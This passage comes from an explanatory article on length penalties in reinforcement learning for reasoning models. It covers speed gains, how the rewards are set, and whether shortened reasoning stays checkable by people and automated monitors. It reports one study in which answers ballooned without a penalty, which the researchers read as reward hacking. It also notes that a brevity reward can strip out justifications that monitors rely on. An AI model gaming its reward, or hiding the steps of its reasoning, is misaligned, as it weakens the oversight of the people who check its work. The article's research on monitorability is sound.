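Shorter responses also make it faster to try a problem many times. DLER's 7B model took 85 seconds to write 256 responses to an average AIME problem, and at least one was right on 83% of problems. The original model took 221 seconds to match that rate with 16 responses. This comparison assumes that a tool such as a proof checker or test suite can pick out the correct response. Without one, the answer is usually chosen by majority vote, and mode accuracy results suggest that longer reasoning can do better in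 that case.

### What developers have reported

Developers report using moderate length penalties alongside other rewards. The Kimi Team introduced its length reward because responses grew much longer during training. The longer responses improved performance but raised costs, and the team notes that people often dislike excessive reasoning.

In 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues at Meituan, who developed LUSPO, added three rewards together: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for the right format, and a scaled-down version of DAPO's penalty,

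$$\min\left(0,\ 0.3\cdot\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}-L}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right).$$

The largest deduction, at the length limit, is 0.3. A correct answer with the wrong format and the maximum length therefore still earns 0.7, more than the 0.5 for a short, well-formatted wrong answer. The sizes of the rewards are enough to give correctness priority, without any added condition.

### Does shorter reasoning remain readable?

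People and automated monitors check a model's reasoning for mistakes or signs of misconduct, and they need the steps that justify the answer. As long as the final answer stays correct, a reward for correctness and brevity increases as much when the model drops a necessary explanation as when it drops a repeated check. However, shorter reasoning may be easier to follow because it contains fewer abandoned attempts.

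None of these experiments tested whether a reader could still follow the reasoning or spot an error in it. The closest evidence comes from *DLER*, which counts each block of text between blank lines as one reasoning step. On AIME, the 7B model's average fell from 461 steps to 118. Wrong answers shrank most, from 736 steps to 131, while correct ones went from 245 to 108. Words such as "Wait" and "However" fell from 207 per response to 51, and the average step shortened from 34 tokens to 29.

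Judging by these numbers, much of the saving seems to have come from shortening long, unsuccessful searches. We can't tell from them whether the remaining steps are complete, because removing a justification lowers the count just as removing a repetition does. Li, Chen and colleagues also compared individual responses and concluded that DRPO kept the model's ability to reflect while removing redundant back-and-forth, but they chose the cases themselves and had no independent readers.

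A length penalty does not always shorten the visible reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) measured the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer separately, in characters. Without a length penalty, the answer grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the team interprets as reward hacking. With the penalty, both grew together and the answer stayed shorter. This result does not show whether the reasoning became clearer.

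To test directly whether the shorter reasoning is easier or harder to check, researchers could take responses from before and after length training, matched for problem and correctness, and insert an error into some of them. Readers who did not know which model wrote each response would look for errors, and researchers would compare their success rate and reading time for the two sets. A second group could mark any step that did not follow from the text before it. The same design would work with an automated monitor in place of the readers.
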